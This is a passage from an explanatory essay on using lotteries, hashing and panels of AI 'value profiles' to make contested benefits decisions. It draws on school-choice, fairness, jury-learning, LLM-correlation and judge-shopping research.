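| One of the top five choices | 97.3% | 45.7% |
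| No school | 1.5% | 44.1% |

New York publishes only aggregate statistics, so the researchers generated individual preference lists that roughly matched those statistics. The exact percentages depend on how they generated the lists, but the gap is very large.

In Chile, where each school draws separately, the share of students who got their first choice was 16 percentage points lower for the unluckiest tenth than for the luckiest, compared with 58.5 points in New York. Chilean students have no single number, so the researchers ranked them by their best draw among their top five schools. The two systems also differ in other ways, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used Chilean students' real preference lists to simulate a switch to a single number. The share with their first choice rose from 53.9 to 56.1 percent, and the share with no school rose by 0.4 points. These averages changed little,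 but a student's luck mattered much more. A good single number helps a student at every school, which favours top choices, while separate draws give students new chances further down their lists.

Amsterdam had a similar trade-off. *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice* (de Haan, Gautier and colleagues, 2015) surveyed students there about their true preferences and simulated both methods. A single lottery gave more students their favourite school, while separate lotteries gave more students one of their top two. But with separate lotteries, 6 percent of students could have swapped places to their benefit without harming anyone else, compared with almost none under a single lottery.

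An invented example shows how these missed swaps arise. Schools X and Y have one place each. Ana and Cas prefer X, and Ben prefers Y. X's lottery ranks them Ben, Cas, Ana, and Y's ranks them Ana, Ben, Cas. At first, X keeps Cas and rejects Ana. Ana then takes Y from Ben, and Ben takes X from Cas, whom Y also rejects. Ana ends up at Y and Ben at X, although each prefers the other's school. With a single lottery, whoever has the best number gets their favourite school, so Ana and Ben can't both miss out in this way.

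Allowing swaps afterwards can give students a reason to misstate their preferences. Che, Grenet and He prove that this is true of any procedure that leaves some students better off than deferred acceptance would and none worse off. Amsterdam used separate lotteries before switching to a single one in 2016, according to *Reducing the role of random numbers in matching algorithms for school admission* (2016).

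Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, explain the advantage of separate draws as an "independent second chance". In their model, schools' rankings can agree more closely about some groups of applicants than others. They prove that when schools' rankings of one group become more correlated, more of that group and fewer of every other group end up without a place. An individual does best with independent draws while everyone else's are correlated.

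The proof assumes that cutoffs fall as correlation rises. *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Assignments with Endogenous School Priorities* (2026) defines a school's cutoff as the lowest lottery number that makes a student eligible. Castera and colleagues show that the assumption always holds for two schools. In simulations with three schools, it failed in about 12 percent of the combinations they tried, but the violations were very small.

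This result matters for offices that use different keys for different people. Suppose three offices each approve half of all applicants. Each online applicant has one random number that all three offices use, while each paper applicant gets a new number at each office. Half of the online applicants are refused by all three offices, compared with only 12.5 percent of the paper applicants. An auditor who looked at only one office would find equal approval rates for the two groups.

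A single number concentrates bad luck in benefits decisions as it does in school admissions, but not all the school results carry over. A single number gives more students their first choice because they compete for a fixed number of places. If a benefit has no cap, the choice of key affects only how refusals are spread among people.

### Near-identical applicants

A content key gives identical files the same draw, but almost identical files can get different draws. Suppose one neighbour's document is ten days late and the other's eleven, and their approval probabilities are 0.60 and 0.58. Most people would expect the two to get the same answer.

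Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, make this expectation precise with a condition called metric fairness. It requires a distance d(x, x′) between 0 and 1 that measures how different two cases are. The approval probabilities are fair if, for every pair of cases,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ α·d(x, x′) + β

Here α limits how quickly the probability may change as two cases become less alike, and β is an extra difference allowed for any pair, however similar. When a hash turns the probabilities into definite answers, the left side becomes the chance before the draw that the two applicants get different answers.

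Let each day of lateness count as a distance of 0.02. The neighbours' approval probabilities also differ by 0.02, so they satisfy the condition with α = 1 and β = 0. How the office draws its thresholds determines whether the final answers also satisfy it.

#### A separate threshold for each file

Cotter and colleagues proposed a hashing scheme that approves a case if

f(x) ≥ (2h(π(x)) − 1) / 2k

The function π puts each case into a cluster, which can contain just that case. The hash function h then gives each cluster a whole number from 1 to k. If k is 10, the possible thresholds are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A case with a probability of 0.60 passes six of the ten. The office picks h at random from a pairwise independent family. This means that for any two clusters, every pair of numbers has probability 1/k². Cotter and colleagues prove that overall rates, such as the approval rate,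 stay close to those of the random classifier if there are many clusters of similar size and k is large.

If each neighbour's file is its own cluster, the chance that they get different answers is almost exactly

0.60 × 0.42 + 0.40 × 0.58 = 0.484

Two coin flips differ half the time, so the near-identical neighbours get different answers almost as often as if the office had flipped a coin for each. Wu, Chen and Liu prove that this can happen to every pair of applicants at once. They place any number of cases extremely close together and give half of them a probability slightly above one half and the rest a probability slightly below it. These probabilities are fair with α = 1 and β = 0, yet with separate thresholds every pair gets different answers nearly half the time. A larger α doesn't help, because the distances can be arbitrarily small.

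The problem is much smaller for clear cases. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.94, the neighbours would get different answers only about 10 percent of the time. But an office uses a draw mainly because some cases are contested, and separate thresholds do the most harm in those cases.

#### One threshold for every case

The office can instead draw a single number r and approve every case with f(x) ≥ r. The neighbours then get different answers only if r falls between 0.58 and 0.60, a 2 percent chance. Wu, Chen and Liu prove that a single random threshold preserves α and β exactly.

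The disadvantage is that the overall approval rate varies more. If 1,000 different applications each have a 0.60 probability of approval, the office approves all of them or none, because it makes only one draw. The average over many possible draws is still 60 percent.

#### A threshold for each group of similar cases

Wu, Chen and Liu also propose a compromise that uses locality-sensitive hashing. This kind of hash puts cases into buckets so that the chance of two cases landing in different buckets equals their distance. If only lateness matters, the office can divide the days into blocks of 50 and pick the starting day at random. A boundary falls between day ten and day eleven with probability 1/50, or 0.02, which is the neighbours' distance. A second hash then gives each bucket its own threshold.

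If the neighbours share a bucket, they get different answers 2 percent of the time, as with a single threshold. If they don't, they get different answers 48.4 percent of the time. The total chance is

0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.484 ≈ 0.029

In general, if the original probabilities are fair with parameters (α, β), the final answers are fair with parameters of at most (α + 1/2, β + ε), where ε is a small rounding error that shrinks as the number of possible thresholds grows. Apart from this error, the limit for the neighbours is 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.03.

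Suppose the 1,000 applications fall evenly into 20 buckets based on other facts, such as the type of excuse. The table compares the three schemes to a fixed cutoff of one half, the standard way to make a random classifier deterministic.

| Threshold | Chance that the neighbours get different answers | Average share approved | Standard deviation of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at one half | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
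| One random threshold | 2% | 60% | 49 points |
| One for each of 20 buckets | 2.9% | 60% | 11 points |
| One for each file | 48.4% | 60% | 1.5 points |

A cutoff of one half always gives the majority's answer, so it loses the spread of human answers. It can still work well when few cases are close. Cotter and colleagues found that on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, the cutoff changed a measure of accuracy by 0.002 and hashing changed it by 0.005. On law school data, however, the cutoff changed it by 0.099, compared with 0.001 for hashing.

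The fairness limits apply to averages over all possible draws, and a particular draw can be worse. Wu, Chen and Liu give an example with α = 1 and 500 possible thresholds. Averaged over draws, at most about 8 percent of pairs within a distance of 0.05 get different answers. For a single draw, Wu, Chen and Liu can guarantee only a 75 percent chance that the share of such pairs getting different answers is 24 percent or lower.

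Some unfairness is unavoidable with any finite set of yes-or-no rules, because each rule has a boundary. Wu, Chen and Liu prove that if facts such as income can vary continuously and the office picks one of n rules at random, β must be at least 1/n. The same limit applies to fixed value profiles. With 100 equally likely profiles, there are always two almost identical applicants who have at least a 1 percent chance of getting different answers.

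The distance is also a choice, which Cotter and colleagues leave to the designer, advising that cases in different clusters should be distinct enough to justify treating them inconsistently. But officers who disagree about need and deadlines also disagree about which cases are alike, so the office can't choose a distance without taking a side in the dispute the draw was meant to settle.

The hash can at least use different facts about a case than the model does. Wu, Chen and Liu suggest measuring the distance between cases only by attributes that should count towards equal treatment, while the model uses whatever helps it predict. But some measures of distance have no locality-sensitive hash, so a designer may have to settle for an approximation.

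### A fixed threshold as a value profile

An office that keeps one threshold for all its cases behaves like a decision-maker with a fixed strictness. If r is 0.3, it approves everything that at least 30 percent of officers would approve, and if r is 0.8, it approves only what most of them accept. This is a value profile with a single dimension. In terms of log-odds, the office approves if

log[f(x) / (1 − f(x))] − log[r / (1 − r)] ≥ 0

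so the threshold adds the same constant to every case, +0.85 when r is 0.3 and −1.39 when r is 0.8. Two offices with different thresholds therefore show only level differences, like two judges of whom one is stricter about everything.

A population of instances with such thresholds can match the human split on every case. If 100 instances have thresholds spread evenly from 0.005 to 0.995, 60 of them approve the late document. But they all rank cases in the same order, so a strict instance never approves anything a lenient one would refuse. People with different priorities often rank cases differently.

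Suppose a second applicant met the deadline, but their need for the benefit is doubtful. The 60 officers who put need first refuse this application, and the 40 who put the deadline first approve it. The table shows how 100 decision-makers would handle both cases under each system. In the last column, each decision-maker has its own secret and uses a separate hash for each file, so the figures are averages.

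| Decision on the two applications | Human officers | Fixed thresholds | Separate draw for each file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve both | 0 | 40 | 24 |
| Approve only the late, needy applicant | 60 | 20 | 36 |
| Approve only the punctual, less needy applicant | 40 | 0 | 16 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 40 | 24 |

Each column has 60 approvals for the late applicant and 40 for the punctual one, so testing one case at a time would show a perfect match. But no fixed threshold can reproduce the view of the 40 officers who put the deadline first, because every instance lenient enough to approve the punctual applicant also approves the late one. With separate draws, some decision-makers approve only the punctual applicant, but they do so by chance and may not favour punctuality in the next case.

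Sibony and Sunstein found that differences in how people react to particular features are often the largest part of human disagreement. Thresholds leave out all these differences, so they could miss most of what separates one officer from another. An auditor can detect the problem only by checking how the same instance decides several cases that involve different conflicts.

### Giving reasons for a refusal

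If the refused neighbour asks why, an office that uses a hash can say that 60 percent of officers would have approved the application, but that the applicant's number was 0.82. Both statements may be true, and the applicant might be able to check them. But the applicant can only dispute the 60 percent estimate, because the 0.82 has nothing to do with need, deadlines or anything else in the file.

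Publishing the number doesn't solve this. New York began releasing students' lottery numbers in 2021 but gave little information about what they meant. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite research suggesting that more privileged families were probably better able to interpret the numbers.

School systems sometimes replace part of the lottery with a criterion that parents can understand and dispute, such as having a sibling at the school. Castera and colleagues say designers commonly do this to make algorithms more deterministic and therefore explainable.

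An office can keep the draw and still provide reasons if the hash selects a value profile instead of an answer. Cotter and colleagues studied the general case, in which a system picks one of n fixed classifiers at random. If profile j has a share pⱼ of the population, and gⱼ(x) is 1 when that profile approves x and 0 when it refuses, the approval probability is

f(x) = p₁g₁(x) + p₂g₂(x) + … + pₙgₙ(x)

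Their method for this situation, called variable binning, groups similar cases into clusters. Each case has a score between 0 and 1. The office draws one random shift for each cluster, adds it to the scores of the cases in that cluster and subtracts 1 from any total that reaches 1. Each profile then handles the cases whose totals fall within its range, which is as wide as the profile's share.

Suppose the need-first profile handles totals below 0.6 and the deadline-first profile handles the rest. If the two neighbours are in the same cluster, have scores of 0.50 and 0.51 and receive a shift of 0.25, their totals are 0.75 and 0.76, so both get the deadline-first profile. They would get different profiles for only 2 percent of possible shifts. Cotter and colleagues found that this method reproduced the random classifier's overall results about as well as hashing did, while treating similar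 cases more consistently.

With this design, the refusal letter can give the missed deadline as the reason, although the other profile might have handled the application on a different shift. If the office stores the selected profile with the file, it can also use that profile for any other question the application raises.

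## What happens if several value profiles decide together?

An office doesn't have to leave each application to a single value profile. It can send the application to several profiles and combine their answers, which makes them an ensemble. There are four main ways to do this:

- The profiles vote, and the majority decides.
- Each profile scores the application, and the office approves it if the average score is high enough.
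- The office picks one profile at random and follows its answer.
- The office shows a human how the profiles split, and the human decides.

### Majority votes

Voting removes most of the spread that the profiles were meant to reproduce. Suppose the office draws three profiles at random for each late-document application, and each profile has a 60 percent chance of favouring approval. The application succeeds if two or three of them favour it, which has a probability of

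3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

Larger panels follow the majority more closely.

| Profiles on the panel | Chance of approval | Chance that two identical applicants with separate panels get different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 46% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 4% |

Drawing a new panel of three for every application is therefore not worthwhile, because it triples the cost and barely reduces the role of luck. An office that wants equal treatment can use one permanent panel of any size, which gives identical applicants the same answer. But then a lot depends on which profiles the office draws for the panel. A permanent panel of three has a 35 percent chance of a majority for refusal, in which case it refuses all 100 late applicants.

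On a large permanent panel, deadline-first profiles lose every vote whether they make up 40 percent of the members or 1 percent, so their share makes no difference to late applicants.

A panel can also be inconsistent even if every member is consistent. Suppose three profiles rank need, deadlines and saving public money as follows:

| Profile | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Need | Deadlines | Saving money |
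| B | Deadlines | Saving money | Need |
| C | Saving money | Need | Deadlines |

When need conflicts with a deadline, A and C outvote B, and the panel favors need. When a deadline conflicts with saving money, A and B outvote C, and the panel favors the deadline. But when need conflicts with saving money, B and C outvote A, and the panel favors saving money. No single ranking of the three values fits all three decisions, a paradox of majority voting that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. An auditor could look up how each member votes, but couldn't say what the panel's priorities are.

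### Averages and random picks

Averaging takes account of how strongly each profile favours its answer. Suppose the 60 need-first profiles give the late document log-odds of +0.5, and the 40 deadline-first profiles give it −1. The average is

0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1

so the office refuses, although most of the profiles would approve. This gives the minority a chance to win when more is at stake for it. But it also gives power to whoever writes the profiles, because doubling all of a profile's weights doubles its influence.

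Averaging log-odds can't produce the inconsistency that voting can. A profile's log-odds are a weighted sum, so the average over all profiles equals the log-odds of one profile with the average weights. The ensemble is then equivalent to a uniform model with compromise priorities, and the office could get the same decisions for less money by running that one profile.

Averaging also keeps any bias that the members share. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used three models from different companies to score other models' diagnoses. Their scores were so similar that using the mean or the median made little difference. But they were consistently stricter than human experts' scores, so the researchers had to calibrate them against 300 expert scores.

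Picking one member at random preserves the 60–40 split but brings back luck, just as randomly assigning applications to fixed profiles does.

### Jury learning

The idea of choosing whose judgments a panel should represent owes much to *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), which studies software that detects toxic online comments. Developers usually have several people rate each comment and train the software on the majority's rating, so the largest group's view prevails even though no one decided that it should. In the dataset the paper uses, 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments, with five ratings per comment. Raters disagreed about whether a comment was toxic 35.9 percent of the time.

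Jury learning works in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each rater would judge a new comment, using the text, the rater's demographic groups and the rater's own past ratings.
2. The designer specifies who should fill the seats on a jury, such as six conservatives and six liberals.
3. The system draws 100 juries that fit this description and predicts each member's rating.
4. It averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict.

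The predictions for individual raters were off by an average of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from treating raters as individuals. This is another reason to base value profiles on people's decisions instead of their demographics.

Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. In the juries of the 16 moderators they analysed, the share of non-White members was 2.9 times that in the original ratings. These juries reversed 13.6 percent of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that were more divisive than average. But the juries also used a model that was more accurate than the classifier, which could explain some of the reversals. Comparing these juries with one that had the original mix of raters would have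 isolated the effect of membership.

For yes-or-no questions, each jury's members vote, and drawing many juries strengthens the majority further. If each of 12 members has a 60 percent chance of favouring approval and a coin toss breaks ties, a single jury approves 75 percent of the time. The median verdict of 100 such juries is almost always approval. Jury learning therefore lets a designer decide who votes but doesn't protect members who are outvoted.

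A later paper, *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), describes a system that instead selects AI judges by how reliable it expects them to be on the item in question. This makes sense when the item has a correct score. For the late document, "reliable" could only mean agreeing with some reference group, which the office would have to choose.

### Reporting the split to a human

An ensemble can also advise a person without making the decision. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built such a system for volunteer moderators on Reddit. A model trained on past decisions predicts how each moderator would respond to a comment. If it predicts disagreement, it recommends that several moderators review the comment.

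In simulations on a large set of toxicity ratings, sending a third of the comments to a panel made decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller dataset based on a real community's rule, 60 percent of comments had to go to a panel. Koshy and colleagues also sketched two ways for moderators to decide. In one, a fixed number of moderators vote. In the other, moderators can see one another's suggestions, and any of them can make the final decision.

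A benefits office could similarly tell a caseworker that 60 of 100 profiles would approve the late document, and give the main reasons on each side. This keeps the disagreement visible, but the caseworker then decides the result. If caseworkers always follow the majority, all 100 identical applicants succeed. If they follow their own priorities, decisions vary between caseworkers as they usually do, and are also affected by any carelessness or prejudice.

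The office should report the share of profiles that favour each verdict. Gordon and colleagues' system instead reports the share of sampled juries that reached each verdict. For the late document, only 60 percent of profiles favour approval, but the share of juries approving could be 75 percent with juries of 12 and 98 percent with panels of 101. A caseworker who saw the 98 percent figure would probably think the case was easy.

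### Can one ensemble replace many decision-makers?

Hedden and Raghavan defend algorithmic monoculture by arguing that an ensemble, one algorithm built from many, can do at least as well as the many used separately, since it could simulate them and reproduce their results. It can often do better because it can use every firm's estimate of a candidate, while a firm deciding separately uses only its own.

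They tested this in simulations with 1,000 job candidates, whose true values had a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate of a candidate's value had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms made the worst hires when they all shared one estimate. They did better with separate estimates, and slightly better again when they shared the average of all the firms' estimates. Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. With ten firms, the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.5/√10, or about 0.16.

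Hedden and Raghavan doubt that building an ensemble is always practical. One firm might use a personality test and another social media, and collecting both for every candidate could cost more than it is worth. An ensemble of human hiring managers would require asking every manager about the candidates, which might defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

There is a deeper problem when the members differ in values. The simulations assume that candidates have one true ranking, which Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge is an idealisation. Consider again the 50 employers of whom 30 prefer experience and 20 prefer potential, with 50 candidates of each kind. Suppose a candidate of the preferred kind is worth 10 to an employer and a candidate of the other kind is worth 4. The average scores are

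experienced candidate: (30 × 10 + 20 × 4) / 50 = 7.6

promising candidate: (30 × 4 + 20 × 10) / 50 = 6.4

An ensemble that ranks candidates by average score gives all 50 jobs to experienced candidates, who are worth an average of 7.6 to the employers who get them. If each employer uses its own ranking, every hire is worth 10. Averaging does worse here because the low scores aren't errors to cancel out.

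The argument about simulation still holds. A single system could store both sets of priorities and apply the right one for each employer, with exactly the same results as 50 separate algorithms. But this system would contain a population of value profiles and would not give everyone the same ranking. So diverse decisions don't require many separate systems, and an office that wants 100 profiles could run them all on one model.

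Averaging also remains useful for questions of fact. Several models could estimate how likely the late applicant's excuse is to be true, and the office could give the average to every profile. The profiles would then disagree only about how to act on that estimate.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Combining factual estimates works best when the models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. In a set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.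 Adding an accurate model to a panel may therefore help less than its accuracy suggests.

Models sometimes agree on an answer marked wrong because the test is flawed, as *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) notes. All 37 models in the paper answered the same 160 questions incorrectly, and on seven of those questions at least 36 models gave the same answer.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of the agreement among the models was probably justified, because all the firms had the same job description and some applicants suited it better.

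Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The effective number of independent votes is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

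where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. The same measure gave 5.8 for the human annotators.

The panel was right 72 percent of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of such gaps. The panel did no better than its best member, and on two other datasets it did worse, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. This comparison makes panels look a little less useful than they are, because the best member wasn't always the same model and an office might not know in advance which one to use.

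Kohli also counts a model as wrong if it agrees with a minority of the annotators. Where people disagree, some of the correlation may therefore come from models reading the sentences the same way. For a panel on values, that is as much of a problem as shared mistakes. If nine models' votes on the late document were correlated to the same degree, the share in favour would typically miss the 60 percent target by about 33 percentage points, compared with about 16 if the votes were independent.

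### When members see each other's answers

Members can also become less independent while they are deciding. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. In the adapted version, AI agents saw 48 song titles, picked four, read the lyrics and recommended the songs they liked. Some groups also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. The study tested 13 models, with one model per group.

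Agents who saw the counts made different recommendations from agents who chose alone. On a standard measure of divergence, the average difference was about nine times as large as in the human experiment, or four times when the songs were listed in order of popularity. In 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. Human choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups, but the models' choices did not do so consistently.

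Reasoning models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison with people is rough because the original participants listened to and downloaded songs. Mixed panels might behave differently from groups built on a single model.

Other models have kept their positions instead of herding. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) simulated the jury from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one dissenter gradually persuades the others. The most common result was a hung jury, because the dissenter didn't change the other jurors' votes. Llama-4-Scout was the only model whose juries reached a verdict. Agents may be easier to sway about unfamiliar songs than about a case they have already taken a position on.

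Discussion can also let one member dominate. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), leading models evaluated chains of reasoning, first independently and then through deliberation. The jury scored about 84.5 with either five members or two, because GPT-5.4 determined the verdict at both sizes. That may be fine when the strongest model is usually right. But in a contested case, the verdict would reflect one model's priorities, and the other members would add expense without changing it.

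A simple calculation shows what herding could do to a vote. Suppose 101 profiles vote in random order, and each follows its own priorities until one side leads by two votes. After that, everyone joins the leading side. Any two successive votes that disagree cancel out, so the chance that approval wins is

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69

Independent voting would give 98 percent. When profiles can see earlier votes, the order of voting matters a great deal, and the final count may look nearly unanimous even if the profiles split 60–40. An office can prevent this by collecting every vote before showing any. Koshy and colleagues' design for panel votes likewise keeps human moderators from seeing how others voted until they have voted themselves.

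### Choosing the members

Chandak and colleagues discuss juries of several models as a way to expose clinicians to different priorities. They call the choice of models, the number of votes and any weighting a "value-laden design decision", and warn that a diverse jury won't necessarily give a representative or coherent recommendation. For example, four of the 12 models they tested gave autonomy much less weight than the physicians as a group did, so a jury of those four would probably underrate it.

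Voting makes the choice of panel members matter more. A permanent panel with seven need-first and five deadline-first profiles approves every late document, but replacing two need-first members with deadline-first ones makes it refuse them all. If the office instead assigned each application to one of the 12 profiles at random, the same change would lower the approval rate only from 58 to 42 percent.

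The voting rule matters as much. If approval requires a two-thirds majority, an application that 60 of 100 profiles support always fails. This rule gives the deadline-first minority a veto, though an office might have a good reason for adopting it.

Gordon and colleagues' system can search for the smallest change in a jury's membership that would reverse its verdict. An office could publish this with its decisions, so applicants would know when the result depended on one or two seats. The system can also vary the membership with the case, for example by including more women when a comment may be misogynistic. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a doctor might consult a jury that reflects a patient's views on quality of life. These are reasonable grounds for departing from the general population's proportions, but the panel would then no longer represent that population.

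They also warn that a designer who chooses racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a company could use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting affected people challenge it, much as parties in American courts can object when the other side removes jurors on improper grounds. In their view, the organisation that uses the classifier remains responsible for the resulting decisions.

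## Can applicants and operators shop for a favourable profile?

When decision-makers have different value profiles, people gain from persona shopping, which means seeking out or configuring the profile most likely to give the answer they want. Applicants can submit the same case to several instances, and operators can choose or rewrite the profiles they run.

### Applicants who try again

An applicant refused over a late document can open a new account and reapply, or apply through another office that uses the same kind of system. If each new instance independently has a 60 percent chance of favouring approval, the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6 percent, the same as under fresh sampling.

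If all 100 applicants are willing to try three times, the distance between the outcomes and the human officers' 60–40 split rises to about 0.34. This happens even though the profiles still match the target distribution, because refused applicants try again and approved ones stop.

| Share of profiles that favour approval | One try | Up to three tries | Up to ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 93.6% | 99.99% |
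| 40% | 40% | 78.4% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.1% | 65.1% |

Repeated tries also nearly eliminate differences between cases. If 60 percent of profiles favour one application and 40 percent favour another, the first is 20 percentage points more likely to get a favourable decision on one try, but less than one point more likely to get at least one in ten tries.

An office that expected everyone to try three times could restore the 60 percent rate by letting only about 26 percent of its profiles favour approval. But a person who followed the rules and applied once would then have about a 26 percent chance of approval.

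Suppose instead that half of the applicants can make three tries and the other half only one. Their chances of approval are 94 and 60 percent. If the budget covers only 60 of the 100 applicants, and the office picks at random among those it has approved, their chances of getting a place become 73 and 47 percent, because applicants with three tries take some places that would otherwise have gone to those with one.

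Peng and Garg prove a general version of this in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023). In their model, each firm estimates every applicant's value with some error and makes an offer to anyone above a cutoff. If all firms share one estimate, an applicant who misses the cutoff at one firm misses it everywhere, so further applications add nothing. If each firm makes its own estimate, every extra application is another chance to get an estimate above the cutoff. Firms that make separate estimates also have to set a higher cutoff to avoid taking on more applicants than they have places for.

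The firms lose too, because a weaker applicant who applies widely can take the place of a stronger one who doesn't. In simulations with 1,000 applicants and 500 places, people who could apply to between six and ten firms always did better, relative to people limited to five or fewer, with separate estimates than with a shared one.

Peng and Garg assume in their model that firms agree on what makes a good applicant, and they leave differing preferences to future work. But the advantage of extra applications depends only on the firms scoring people separately, so it should also exist when the scores differ because the firms' values do.

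Access to extra tries is unequal. Peng and Garg cite figures showing that a single US college application can cost up to $100, and that students who submitted 15 or more applications in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Diverse algorithms give people some control over their own prospects, but Hedden and Raghavan conclude that some of this control may be undesirable because wealthier people can usually make more use of it, though they note that unemployed people may have more time to apply. Software that fills in forms could make extra tries nearly free for everyone, which would narrow the gap but move the outcomes further from the target.

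But applying to several decision-makers also protects people from systemic rejection. Someone who applies to ten employers is doing an ordinary job search, since each employer has its own job to offer and its own view of a good employee. Someone who sends one form to three instances of a benefits office is asking the same institution the same question three times, which defeats the purpose of assigning the case to one instance.

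### Judge shopping

None of this work includes observations of people shopping among AI decision-makers. Peng and Garg rely on proofs and simulations, and Hedden and Raghavan leave the question of how people respond in practice to future research. Shopping for human judges is much better documented in US federal courts, where litigants have done it both by choosing a judge in advance and by refiling until they were assigned one they liked.

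Some choice is lawful, because the rules on where a lawsuit can proceed often leave several options (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Fackrell (2026) writes in *Judge Shopping & Schedule A (Guest Blog Post)* that plaintiffs may often choose their court but aren't supposed to choose their judge.

In some places, plaintiffs can choose their judge by choosing where to file. Most of the 94 federal district courts select judges at random, but some assign a case within the division where the plaintiff files it, and a few divisions have only one judge. According to Brookings' *Effort to curb judge shopping at the federal courts explained*, the chief judge of the Northern District of Texas ordered in 2022 that every case filed in Amarillo go to Matthew Kacsmaryk. Two months later, a group of physicians filed a case there knowing he would be their judge.

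The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, responded in March 2024. Its new policy, described in U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024), is that courts should draw a judge from the whole district for any civil suit that seeks to block or compel a state or federal policy. The Conference's committee reasoned that having a local judge matters less when a ruling affects a whole state or the country.

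After complaints that the policy conflicted with a law letting each court divide its own work, the committee said the policy was guidance, not a mandate, as ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* reports. Godbey (2024), by then chief judge in Northern Texas, wrote to Senator Chuck Schumer that the law gives courts wide latitude. His court's judges had met and agreed to change nothing for the time being, according to CNN (2024).

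They were still assigning cases by division in September 2026, according to a New York Times reporter quoted in *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (Suarez and Corning, 2026). The reporter also said that the federal government increasingly files there. The Department of Justice had once complained that plaintiffs were exploiting single-judge divisions, and asked for a binding rule after judges refused to transfer its cases. Demand Justice, which campaigns against the practice, cites reporting that most chief judges haven't acted on the policy.

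Orders from someone with authority over assignment worked better. One judge in Waco, Texas, used to receive every patent case filed there. After his district's chief judge ended that arrangement, his patent cases fell from 700 in 2022 to 207 in 2023, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judiciary's new policy aims to restrict judge shopping*.

Large bankruptcies had become even more concentrated. LSTA, a trade association for the corporate loan market, reports that one Houston judge handled 39 percent of them in 2020. Shopping can therefore undo much of a population's diversity even when nobody's values change, because a large share of the cases goes to one profile. The federal courts in Manhattan and eastern Virginia have since begun assigning large bankruptcies at random.

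Random assignment doesn't stop people from trying again for a more favourable decision-maker. Fackrell describes intellectual-property suits in Chicago that name large numbers of defendants at once, which some judges there allow and others don't. A plaintiff assigned a sceptical judge drops all but one defendant, then sues the rest in a new case that goes to a new judge, sometimes repeatedly.

In January 2026, one of these judges found that a plaintiff had already dropped the same defendants three times in cases assigned to two of his colleagues. He called the tactic a wilful abuse of the judicial process and dismissed the case permanently. But he imposed no other penalty, and Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Greer Burns Law Firm Sanctioned for “Willfully Abusive” and “Egregious” SAD Scheme* (2026) expresses doubt that this will deter anyone.

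Punishing people for their motives is also difficult. In Alabama, a judge reprimanded three civil rights lawyers who had dropped two lawsuits after the cases reached him, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge sanctions 3 LGBTQ rights lawyers for 'malignant practice'*. Law360's *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al* reports that two of them argued on appeal in January 2026 that the judges were trying to rewrite the rules of civil procedure. A benefits office can avoid such disputes by sending any withdrawn application back to the same instance when the applicant resubmits it, whatever the reason for the withdrawal.

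### Operators who choose the profile

Shopping by an operator affects more people than shopping by an applicant, because the operator's choice of profile changes the outcome for everyone it serves rather than in one case. The operator can choose a profile that makes decisions stricter or more lenient.

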